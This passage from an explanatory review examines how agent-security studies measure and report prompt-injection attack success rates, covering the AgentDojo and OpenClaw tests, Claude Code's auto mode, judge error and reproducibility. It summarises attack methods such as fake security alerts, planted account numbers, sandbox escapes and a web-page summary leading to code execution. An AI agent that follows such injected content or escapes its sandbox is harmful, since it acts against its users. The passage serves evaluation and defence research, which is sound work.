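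A low attack success rate means more if the attacks were developed on the target itself, or on a substitute at least as hard to break. If the report doesn't name the substitute, readers can't tell whether the target resisted strong attacks or the attacks were unsuited to it.

### Thousands of attacks, or a few tricks?

A large number of attacks can make a test look more thorough than it was. Automated tools tend to find one trick that works and reuse it with small changes, and each version may count as a separate attack.

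*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment with two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the same small model, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the PISmith-trained version on 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained version on 11.

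With only 40 tasks, that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), but the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups tried. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't stop reworded versions of one attack from inflating the number of successes. In Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks by comparing digital fingerprints of the text, which change completely if one character changes. A participant who reworded a working attack fifty times could therefore add fifty successes. Reporting how many distinct techniques worked, and on how many targets, would make this repetition visible.

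### Claude Code's auto mode: 0% or 80%?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, separate from the tests in the system cards. The testers ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 runs succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack success rates for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were also zero.

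The earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of runs comes from the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent runs, $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the true success rate. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is about 0.4% with $n = 720$ and about 4% with $n = 72$. The smaller figure is an upper bound on the average success rate if someone reran the same 72 scenarios under the same conditions. Most readers care about new scenarios, so they need the 4% bound, which applies to the share of new, similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed at least once in ten runs. Even that bound covers only attacks of the kind Trajectory Labs sampled.

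The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed. With permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If all three models faced all 720 runs, that is two successes in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The testers had tuned the attacks on the older Opus 4.7, so the test partly measures how well those attacks transfer to other models. The same attacks did work on some current agents, succeeding in 19.03% of runs against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with full access and in 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review.

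In late August 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi, reported a much higher rate for Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes a targeted attack in which a request to summarize a web page led to an attacker's code running on the user's computer. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger tested three variants five times each, and they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

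A 60% success rate in five runs means three successes. The exact 95% interval extends from the value of $p$ at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance to the value at which three or fewer would, which gives 15% to 95%. For four successes in five runs, the interval is 28% to 99%. Pooling the variants gives 10 or 11 successes in 15 runs, and the interval for 10 is 38% to 88%. Rehberger did too few runs to show whether the attack works half the time or nearly always, but the results rule out a success rate near zero for this attack.

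Both results can be right because one is an average over many attacks and the other is the success rate of a single attack chosen because it works. Suppose one attack idea in a thousand succeeds 70% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 0.07%, and a test of 72 randomly chosen ideas has a 93% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who finds it still succeeds 70% of the time. Rehberger's rate excludes the runs presumably spent developing the attack, as it should if it is meant to measure how dangerous the finished attack is.

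The attacks may also belong to different categories. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's argument that Rehberger's attack was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A test of resistance to injected instructions could miss such an attack no matter how many scenarios it included. The version of Claude Code may have differed too, since Trajectory Labs tested the one available on July 17.

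Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive". The Next Web reports that, according to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature and not a security guarantee. That is reasonable for a best-effort filter, but a reader who saw only the 0% figure would expect stronger protection.

Anthropic publishes other figures for auto mode that are well above zero. Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, and 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research after Anthropic had strengthened it. In both tests the dangerous action was already in place and only the classifier could stop it, whereas in the test by Trajectory Labs an attack first had to fool the model. All three numbers can fairly be called the failure rate of auto mode.

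### What counts as one attack, and what counts as a success?

The choice of denominator alone can change an attack success rate several-fold. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all tries, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 tries that participants submitted gives 12.8%. The lower rate includes rough drafts, while the higher one leaves out failures that participants could see for themselves. Either rate is defensible if researchers state which one they are reporting.

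A successful attack can also be trivial or disastrous. In one CAISI test, the attacker's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between goals, and CAISI notes that even a low rate for mass data theft could be a serious concern. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts at each goal would almost certainly have achieved all five, so here too some goals were much harder than the average suggests.

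Even an automatic check of the final result can be wrong. Sakib and colleagues corrected three of AgentDojo's banking checks, which had missed attacks that reached the attacker's goal by an unexpected route. CAISI had earlier fixed bugs in the benchmark's attack scenarios. Two teams that both report "AgentDojo" results may therefore define success differently.

Where a language model acts as judge, its mistakes matter most at low rates. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between the true criterion for success and the judge, which only approximates it. If the true success rate is $q$, the judge recognizes a share $s$ of real successes and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, then

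$$\text{measured rate} = s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

Suppose a fairly good judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks ($s = 90\%$) and counts 1% of failed attacks as successes ($f = 1\%$). It would report a true success rate of 50% as 45.5%, which is a small error. But it would report a true rate of 0.5% as 1.4%, and most of those reported successes would be false. A model with a true rate of 1% would score 1.9%, so the judge would hide much of the difference between the two models. Repeated attempts increase the number of targets with a false success. If the judge's errors were independent, it would report a success within ten attempts on almost 10% of targets, even for a perfectly secure agent.

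Judges that also score style or concealment need a cutoff, and the choice can be partly arbitrary. In the competition, a reply had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues based that cutoff on experience from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Also publishing the rates at cutoffs of 6 and 8 would show how much the rates depend on the choice.

Finally, some defenses lower the attack success rate by making the agent less useful. One that Sakib and colleagues tested withheld tools from the agent. This reduced the success rate of attacks through both tool results and tool descriptions to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. PIGuard also reduced task completion on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

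Those figures come from runs without an attack. Utility under attack has to be measured separately, because a defense may not affect ordinary tasks but still stop the agent from finishing whenever it encounters a suspicious email. An attacker who can't steal anything could then still prevent the user from completing the task.

Agents that fail for unrelated reasons distort the attack success rate in the same way. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office environment because, in 52.9% of preliminary runs, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. At that failure rate, the attack success rate there could not have exceeded 47.1%, however weak the agent's resistance. Leaving the environment out avoids this problem but limits the results to banking, travel and Slack. If testers publish the counts for all four possible outcomes (user's task only, attacker's task only,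 both or neither), readers can see in how many of the "blocked" attacks the agent completed the user's task.

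## What do papers, companies and security firms report, and what do they leave out?

Most security papers don't give enough detail to identify the model they tested. The best evidence comes from Evertz and colleagues, who also ran the snapshot and quantization experiments described earlier. They surveyed all 72 peer-reviewed papers they found on language models and security at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common flaws, then discussed their disagreements.

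Of the 72 papers, 53 (73.6%) described the model insufficiently, for example by omitting the snapshot or the quantization level. Another nine (12.5%) did so for part of the work. At most ten papers therefore identified every model they used. Insufficient model descriptions made up 53 of the 134 flaws that the reviewers marked as fully present.

None of the 62 papers acknowledged the problem. Evertz and colleagues take this as a sign of low awareness, and comparison with other flaws supports this. Of the papers that relied on unchecked labels from a language model, 60% acknowledged it, as did 42% of those that had to cut off long inputs. But the zero may also reflect how easy the problem is to fix. An author who realizes that "GPT-4" is ambiguous can add the snapshot in a few words, and the paper is then no longer counted among those with the problem. Unreliable labels are harder to fix, because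 an author may be unable to afford better ones and can then only admit the weakness.

In one experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech whose original paper named the model only as "GPT-4". They tried three candidates. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts, a January 2024 preview caught 41%, and GPT-4.1 caught 62%. They describe all three as GPT-4 snapshots, although elsewhere in their paper they list the January preview under GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment therefore overstates how much a missing date matters when the model's name is otherwise exact, but it does show how much results can vary when authors use a family name for several products.

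The 73.6% counts papers with missing information, many of which may still have reached sound conclusions. A missing snapshot could hide a threefold difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost none for GPT-4, but readers can't tell which case applies.

Evertz and colleagues also found that 34 papers (47.2%) generalized to models they had not tested, for example from small open models to large commercial ones. Only 14 of these did so throughout, while 19 did so in part and one probably did. Five of the 34 acknowledged it. In another 23 papers (31.9%), the authors used, or probably used, either the same fixed prompt for every model or a prompt that was not detailed enough for the task. A fixed prompt can bias a comparison toward a model that happens to suit its format.

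The survey covers language-model security broadly and has no separate figure for agents. Only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of models themselves, while the others use models for jobs such as finding software bugs. Authors and reviewers may have become more careful since 2024. On the other hand, the papers came from leading peer-reviewed conferences, and an agent study has more to report than a study of a model alone.

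### What agent studies release

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked more closely at 22 experimental ones, along with 11 benchmarks. To be among the 22, a study had to have released at least one thing that outsiders could inspect. The review therefore can't show how many agent studies release nothing. It does show what the more open ones provide:

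| Material released | Studies, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Attack prompts or similar material | 22 |
| Code | 20 |
| Datasets or test cases | 15 |
| Evaluation scripts or configurations | 8 |

The last row matters most for settings, because a configuration file can record a temperature or a permission that the paper omits. The count of eight is probably too low. For example, Baek and colleagues don't credit AgentDojo with evaluation scripts, but its success checks are public, which let Sakib and colleagues correct three of them. Released code can also contain settings even if nobody labeled it as a configuration.

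Baek and colleagues list model versions and settings first among the things a reproduction has to document, but they don't count how many studies provide them. Their overview has a column for each study's "target system / framework" but none for the underlying model. One entry reads "LangChain, Bing Chat, Copilot", and another names two cloud services, each of which offers many models. For some benchmarks they give the number of models tested, but not their names. The overview shows that an attack worked on AutoGen or MetaGPT, but readers have to open the original paper to find out which model the system used. That choice is defensible in a survey of attack types, but anyone who cites the overview will pass on the framework's name without the model's.

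The review also found that studies use "attack success rate" for very different events. The term can mean that a model wrote forbidden text, picked a malicious tool, disclosed information or changed something in an outside system. Baek and colleagues suggest separating three levels:

- model compromise, where hostile content changes the model's response
- agent compromise, where it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action
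- system impact, where a harmful change in the outside world can be verified

Two attacks from their review show how much these levels can differ. In one, an attacker intercepts messages between agents and succeeds if the agents change their answers to multiple-choice questions in a prescribed way. In AgentDojo, the attacker has to get the agent to carry out a task, such as making a payment. If the first test reported an 80% success rate and the second reported 20%, the two results could not be ranked, even if both teams had used the same model.

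Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defense, so the other 15 don't measure how much one would have helped.

### Three studies of 2026, item by item

The earlier sections identified details that can change an attack success rate. The table shows whether three of the studies they relied on report them. All three studies tested OpenClaw with several models. The last column covers only the main text of a much longer paper.

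| Detail | Shan and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Product names, no snapshots | Product names, no snapshots | Product names, no snapshots |
| Framework version | "Main development branch", no commit | OpenClaw 2026.3.11 or 2026.3.12, Nanobot 0.8.2, NemoClaw 0.1.0 | None |
| Prompts | An example for each of 47 scenarios, no system prompt | Default system prompts, attack designs described | In each task's configuration file |
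| Sampling and reasoning settings | None | None | None |
| Runs per case | Not stated | Three, majority outcome | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Approval layer on "strict" policy, workspace limits not enforced | Framework defaults | Some guardrails mentioned, no settings |
| Test dates | None | None | None |
| Material released | Code | Code and data promised | Open-source platform |

Three studies are too few to show how common these omissions are. But none of them gives a model snapshot, a temperature or a reasoning setting, which were among the easiest details to copy from the test scripts. The code that Shan and colleagues released, or the task files from Chen and colleagues, may contain some of the missing settings.

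#### Which model was "Qwen3 Max"?

Shan and colleagues name their six models and cite a release document for each, such as a system card. For "Qwen3 Max" they cite a post about Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, so readers can't tell whether the tests used that version or the ordinary one. The difference could affect the model's ranking, second of six, in either direction, because reasoning lowered the attack success rate in some of Anthropic's tests and raised it in others.

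Shan and colleagues warn that developers keep updating their models and that the versions they tested may not represent later behavior. The warning is correct, but they don't report the versions or test dates, so a reader can't check whether it applies.

Wei and colleagues give two different lists of the models they tested. Their results cover Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, but their appendix lists GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Only Kimi K2.5 is on both lists. The main text uses the first list consistently, so the second is probably left over from an earlier plan. Someone who relied on the appendix could easily attribute GPT-5.1's 75% attack success rate to GPT-5.4.

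#### Which OpenClaw?

Wei and colleagues give OpenClaw's version as 2026.3.11 in one place and 2026.3.12 in another. The inconsistency looks careless but probably has little practical effect, because the version numbers appear to be dates and the two releases would be a day apart.

The missing version in the study by Shan and colleagues could matter more. "Main development branch" means the newest code at the time, which changes constantly. A commit identifier, which marks one exact state of the software, would have shown which code they used. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that OpenClaw changed an important default around the end of March 2026. From versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1 onward, it automatically runs commands in a sandbox if the owner has not configured this and a suitable environment is available.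 Both versions that Wei and colleagues mention came before the change, but it is unclear from the study by Shan and colleagues whether theirs did.

Wei and colleagues used each framework's default system prompt and tools. Describing a configuration this way is brief, but readers need the version number to look up what the defaults were. OpenClaw's version number is also a date, so the OpenClaw tests can't have taken place before 11 March 2026, even though the paper gives no test dates.

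#### What did the safeguards do?

Shan and colleagues describe their approval layer in some detail, but they are inconsistent about how many patterns of risky behavior it includes. They mention 35 in their experimental setup and more than 55 in their description of the design. Perhaps they added patterns after the tests. If so, anyone who tests the released version would be evaluating a stronger defense than the one that produced the published results.

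Shan and colleagues also don't say who, if anyone, answered the approval requests during the tests, and they list an evaluation with real human operators as future work. The layer blocks a held command if nobody answers in time. If nobody answered, every held command counted as blocked, including any that a sensible user would have allowed.

#### Six, eight or nine agents?

Chen and colleagues refer to "six agent configurations" in their setup and to eight agents in their results. Eight is the correct number for the attacks, since the setup names eight pairings of model and framework. Their table of ordinary tasks has nine pairings because it adds GPT-5.1 on the OpenAI Agents SDK.

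The ninth has a good explanation. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the substitute model for developing their attacks and kept attacks that succeeded against it. An attack success rate for GPT-5.1 would have been close to 100% by design, so it would have meant little.

### Details that studies report well

Chen and colleagues also report that they allowed up to ten rounds of revision for each attack. Many studies of transferred attacks leave out the substitute model and the limit on revisions, but this one gives both. GPT-5.2 had the highest indirect rate of any OpenAI model they tested, possibly in part because it is closely related to the substitute.

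Wei and colleagues report their failures at length, which is unusual. They tried 23 designs for web page attacks. The first 12 showed the agent a convincing dashboard with false numbers, and none worked on any of the models, because the agents gave more weight to the user's own files. A fake alert finally worked by warning that the agent's correct data had a legal or security problem. The email attacks took five generations of designs. A false account number in a single email failed because the agent compared it with other files, and it succeeded only when the researchers had planted the same number in five places.

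The 20% success rate for web attacks on Sonnet 4.6 covers only designs that survived a long search, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker's first attempt would work. The results may also be biased, because some of the surviving attacks may suit Gemini better. In the case Wei and colleagues describe, the fake alerts worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but not on Sonnet 4.6. Readers could not have considered either point if the paper had presented only the final 120 cases.

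Jin and colleagues released their whole benchmark of poisoned skills, including the scripts that decide whether each attack succeeded, so readers can check the rule behind any result. Three experts reviewed each case, and then two language models, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1, scored the quality of the cases. Because Jin and colleagues name these models, readers can see that GLM-5.1 was also one of the models under test. The overlap is probably harmless, because GLM-5.1 rated the design of the cases and did not decide whether attacks succeeded.

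Evertz and colleagues follow their own advice and give exact identifiers, even for a model that only helped to filter keywords ("gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14"). They also credit Microsoft for documenting a 2024 update to its small open model Phi-3 Mini, which kept the same name. Microsoft published scores for both versions and recorded which commit contained the update. These few lines of text let someone with an older copy of the model see which scores apply.

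### What companies disclose

Anthropic's recent system cards describe settings more specifically than any of the three studies in the table. For the injection tests described earlier, the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 state whether the model reasoned, which safeguards were active and how many attempts the attacker had. The later card also reports how many requests a fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered. Without that number, readers would have attributed Opus 4.8's weakness to Fable 5.1.

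Only the developer could have supplied that number reliably. An outside tester sends a request to a product and gets an answer, but may have no way to tell which filters ran. Companies have the same limit when they test each other's products, as in Anthropic's comparison with its competitors.

Anthropic discloses less about the software around its models, such as its agents' system prompts. A company also chooses which tests to commission and publish. Detailed settings let readers interpret the published tests, but they don't show whether unpublished tests had worse results.

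### Rankings by product name

The ZeroLeaks score of "2/100" for OpenClaw is the clearest case of a ranking without a model, but research papers also leave the model out. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues call Google ADK the most vulnerable agent to indirect attacks and Claude Code the most robust, without naming the model for either. They add "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" in brackets for OpenClaw's high rate against direct attacks, presumably because OpenClaw ran with three models and the other two agents with only one each. But readers most need the model's name for agents that ran with only one, because nothing else in the ranking suggests that the model could be responsible.

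Wang and colleagues ranked OpenClaw and five related products, with different models behind some of them. When Zheng and colleagues summarize that study, they name all six products but refer to the models only as "various backbone models". They also name no model when they cite three other results: a 58.9% pass rate in a safety audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw's earlier name), a 95.5% success rate for attacks that plant a lasting backdoor, and a rise in attack success from 24.6% to between 64% and 74% after an attacker poisons part of the agent's stored state. The original papers may well name the models, but a reader of the summary would take all of these results as facts about OpenClaw.

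Zheng and colleagues wrote for users without technical training, who are unlikely to look up the originals. They also built a tool for these users, Aegis4All, which inspects an OpenClaw installation and scores it out of 100. Its 20 checks include administrator rights, open network ports, stored passwords and backups. After the recommended repairs, the score rose from 58 to 76 on a Linux machine and from 62.5 to 76.5 on a Windows machine.

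None of the 20 checks concerns the underlying model, so the same installation would get the same score with Claude Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek V3.2. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 39 of the 47 attacks and DeepSeek V3.2 blocked 8. The checks are sensible, and an owner who fixes an open port is safer with any model. But a user who sees "76/100" could easily take it for an overall security rating.

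The two scores out of 100 for OpenClaw measure almost entirely different things. ZeroLeaks tests how a model responds to hostile messages, while Aegis4All inspects the permissions and does not assess the model. Neither score can be converted into the other, and an installation could do well on one and terribly on the other.

Some industry rankings do better. PromptArmor's lists each model's version and reasoning effort, so readers can see the gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 rather than a single entry for "Grok".

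### How 45% became 17%

Zheng and colleagues also cite the study by Shan and colleagues, writing that in an evaluation of 47 scenarios, "the average defense success rate was only 17%". In that study, 17% is the average for sandbox escapes, which made up only three of the 47 scenarios. One asked the agent to open a file through a path leading out of its workspace, one asked directly for a system log, and one used a link inside the workspace that pointed to a password file.

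Three scenarios and six models make 18 tests, so 17% corresponds to three blocks:

$$\frac{3}{18} \approx 16.7\%$$

The average over all 47 scenarios follows from the number that each model blocked:

$$\frac{39+32+23+13+11+8}{6 \times 47} = \frac{126}{282} \approx 44.7\%$$

The misquoted figure makes OpenClaw look much weaker than it was in the tests. By that figure, about 39 of the 47 attacks got through on average, but the true average was 26.

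In their abstract, Shan and colleagues introduce the 47 scenarios and then describe OpenClaw as highly susceptible to sandbox escapes, "with an average defense rate of only 17%". The abstract gives no overall average, no other rate for OpenClaw without the approval layer, and no model names, so a hurried reader could easily mistake 17% for the rate across all 47 scenarios. The same number also appears elsewhere in the paper with other meanings. DeepSeek V3.2 blocked 17.0% of all scenarios, and the approval layer raised the rate for GPT 5.3 Codex by 17.0 points.

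The misquoted sentence happens to be accurate for one of the six agents, OpenClaw with DeepSeek V3.2, which blocked 17% of the 47 attacks. OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83%, so for an owner who uses that model, 17% is about the share of attacks that the agent failed to block.

Even the corrected average of 45% would not be useful to owners, because nobody runs OpenClaw on an average of six models. The average also depends on which models the researchers included. Leaving out DeepSeek would have raised it to about 50% with no change to OpenClaw.

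The 17% has another limitation, even when quoted correctly. During the tests without the approval layer, Shan and colleagues logged commands that reached outside the workspace but did not block them, to observe the agent's natural behavior. The "sandbox escape" rate therefore mostly reflects how often a model declined to try, not how well an enforced sandbox would have contained the agent. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless present the rate as evidence that OpenClaw's default security measures have limited effect.

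Chen and colleagues report that moving GPT-5.2 from the OpenAI Agents SDK to OpenClaw reduces attack success by a combined total of about 31%. That figure appears to be the sum of two drops, 20.2 percentage points for direct attacks and 11.1 for indirect ones. Because these are separate sets of attacks, the drops should be averaged, which gives about 16 points. Someone who read the 31% as a drop in percentage points would expect the indirect rate to fall from 46.7% to about 16%, but it fell to 35.6%.

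## Can someone else repeat the result later?

Repeating an agent security result can mean three different things, and each requires different information.

| Aim | What it can reveal | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test on the same system | A fluke or a mistake in the original run | Code, attack texts and settings, plus access to the same model snapshot and framework version |
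| Rebuild the test from its description | An unreported detail that affects the rate | Versions, prompts, tools, attack method and counting rule, all in writing |
| Test the conclusion on a new system | Whether the finding applies beyond the systems first tested | A precise conclusion, the method for developing attacks, and the original configuration to help explain any disagreement |

A rerun becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the model, but the other two remain possible as long as someone has a good enough description.

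### How close did a repeat of AgentDojo come?

Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests from the British AI Security Institute, includes its own version of AgentDojo. Tests with this version in June 2025 covered two models already on AgentDojo's leaderboard, using the same model snapshots and an attack of the same name.

| Model snapshot | Measure | Leaderboard | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
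| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Attack success rate | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| | Utility under attack | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Attack success rate | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| | Utility under attack | 77.3% | 71.9% |

Claude's attack success rate differed from the original result by no more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.4). GPT-4o's fell by 16 points, far more than chance would explain, although its utility barely changed. GPT-4o was still much easier to hijack than Claude, but the gap between their attack success rates shrank from 40 points to 23.

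The two tests used different sets of cases. The leaderboard percentages are consistent with AgentDojo's original 629 pairs of user task and attacker goal, with 300 successful attacks on GPT-4o. Inspect Evals uses the tasks from version 1.2.1, which has 949 pairs according to Peng and colleagues. All 320 additional pairs are in Workspace, the office environment, where the number of attacker goals rose from 6 to 14. Inspect Evals lists one fewer Slack task, for a total of 944 pairs.

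If every attack in the new Workspace pairs had failed and nothing else had changed, GPT-4o's 300 successes would give

$$\frac{300}{944} \approx 31.8\%$$

This is almost exactly the rate that Inspect Evals measured. But it would require GPT-4o to resist all 320 new attacks, which is doubtful. Successful attacks on Claude rose from 46 to about 80, so some of the new ones probably worked on it. Inspect Evals also runs the agent and its tool calls with its own software, which may have contributed to GPT-4o's lower rate. Separate rates for each environment would show how much of the drop came from the new cases.

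Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report a third result for GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Using the same attack on the 949-pair version, they found an attack success rate of 57.7% without a defense. They may have used a different snapshot of GPT-4o or averaged the results differently.

The averaging method alone can change the overall success rate substantially. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, attacks in tool results succeeded 10.2% of the time in Workspace and 39% to 58% in the other three environments. Their overall rate of 37.5% counts each environment equally. Weighting the rates by the original 629 pairs gives 32.0%, and weighting them by the 949 pairs gives 24.6%. Sakib and colleagues don't state which version they used, but it was presumably a later one, because their Workspace tests have 70 or 112 runs per model, which are multiples of 14 but not of 6.

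### Which AgentDojo?

Debenedetti and colleagues described their 97 user tasks and 629 pairs as a "first version" and designed AgentDojo so that others could extend it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) extended it in *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which fixed bugs and removed some low-quality tasks. It also added Workspace attacks that steal data in bulk and a terminal environment in which attackers try to run their own code. The original project later adopted most of the bug fixes and the data-theft attacks, but results from the two versions can still differ.

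Even the standard command in Inspect Evals runs a different test from the one in its published table. By default, it replaces Workspace with an extended version that has 42 user tasks and 15 attacker goals, which brings the total to 1,014 pairs. The published results don't include the extension.

*SecPO* (2026) shows how to prevent this confusion. It reports the AgentDojo version, the name of the attack and the index numbers of the tasks used for adaptive attacks. Its software checks that each of the 80 intended pairs appears exactly once. For tasks from DTap, Chen and colleagues' platform, the software also verifies a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the task file.

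### When the benchmark makes the task impossible

Repeating a flawed test exactly will reproduce its flaws. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the agent needs. For example, the attacker's text can replace the items and amounts on a bill the user wants to pay. The agent then can't pay the bill correctly even if it ignores the attack, and a defense that removes the malicious text can't restore the amounts.

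Some success checks were also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague. The check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary fails if it also sends the colleague another message.

GPT-4o completed 83.0% of user tasks without attacks. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed both kinds of problem, its utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, so about half of the apparent loss came from the benchmark. This estimate is rough because the fairer checks might also raise the 83.0%. Debenedetti and colleagues had reported that most models lose 10 to 25 points of utility under attack, and some of that loss probably came from the benchmark too.

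*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a related flaw. AgentDojo lets an attacker edit certain fields, including a Slack channel's identifier. When the researchers allowed edits to the identifier, the saved correct solution failed in 40 of 132 cases because its tool calls no longer pointed to the original channel.

Benchmark flaws can also inflate the attack success rate. Agent Security Bench, another widely used test, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

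Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of several defenses, including MELON and CaMeL, so they copied the published figures into their comparison. MELON's attack success rate of 0.95% therefore appears next to an undefended rate that a different team measured, possibly with a different setup.

### The model behind the name

The same model name can refer to different versions. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and NIST found it significantly more robust than the earlier version against hijacking attacks that testers had used before. Someone who reran an old test on "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" after the upgrade could have concluded that the original result was wrong.

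A dated identifier solves this problem only while the developer still offers that snapshot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retire older hosted models, and outsiders can't keep copies. The comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was possible in June 2025 because both snapshots were still available.

Even careful archives can contain ambiguous model names. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tests language models as attackers and releases all 400 run logs, the code and the target system's configuration. It also gives the exact model name sent to each provider. "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" includes a date, but "gpt-4o-mini" and "gemini-2.5-flash-lite" do not.

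#### One model, many hosts

Many companies host the same open model, and a routing service may send successive requests to different hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. Providers of the same model differed in how much text they accepted, which request formats they supported and how they reported errors. They can also choose different levels of quantization and add their own safety filters.

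Li and colleagues work on AI Ping, a service that routes requests, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of provider matters. They didn't test whether different hosts of one model gave equivalent answers. Still, in the earlier results, CodeLlama's rate at 4 bits was 15% or 58% depending on who had packaged it, which suggests that the host could matter a lot for security.

Sakib and colleagues accessed all 13 of their models through OpenRouter, a routing service. They list the model identifiers, five of which contain a date, but they don't name the hosts that ran the models. They write in the main text that the access dates are in the appendix, but they aren't. For an open model such as Qwen3-32B, a tester who copied every published setting could still use a different host.

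### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, a model always picks the next word with the highest score, so the same input should always give the same output. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1 \quad\text{but}\quad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

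In the second sum, the 1 is so small compared with $10^{20}$ that rounding removes it. The rounding differences inside a language model are far smaller. They can arise because a server usually processes requests from several users together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ.

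The longer a run is, the more likely a repeat is to diverge from it. If each word independently had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, two runs of 2,000 words would diverge 18% of the time. For an agent, one changed word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different text and changes what the agent does next.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that one scenario took a different number of steps in two runs at temperature zero, although the overall rates were stable.

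Sakib and colleagues' data also contain a sign of this. In a small additional experiment, they ran four scenarios five times each at temperature zero. If the five repeats of each scenario had agreed, every attack success rate would be a multiple of 25%. Qwen3-32B's rate was 65%, so the repeats of at least one scenario must have disagreed. Rounding could be the cause, but so could a change of host between runs. The other three models' rates were all multiples of 25%, which suggests that their repeats added little information.

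Testers should therefore try to reproduce a rate and its uncertainty, not an individual transcript. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) ran its tests of Progent, a defense that restricts an agent's tools, three times on an open model. On average, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the runs varied little. The drop is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but repeating the same setup can't reveal a mistake that affects every run.

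### Frameworks, websites and withheld attacks

Frameworks change quickly too. A tester who installs today's OpenClaw to check a result from early March 2026 may get automatic sandboxing that the original agent lacked. Installing the old version helps if the study recorded which version it used and that version still works with the model provider's current interface.

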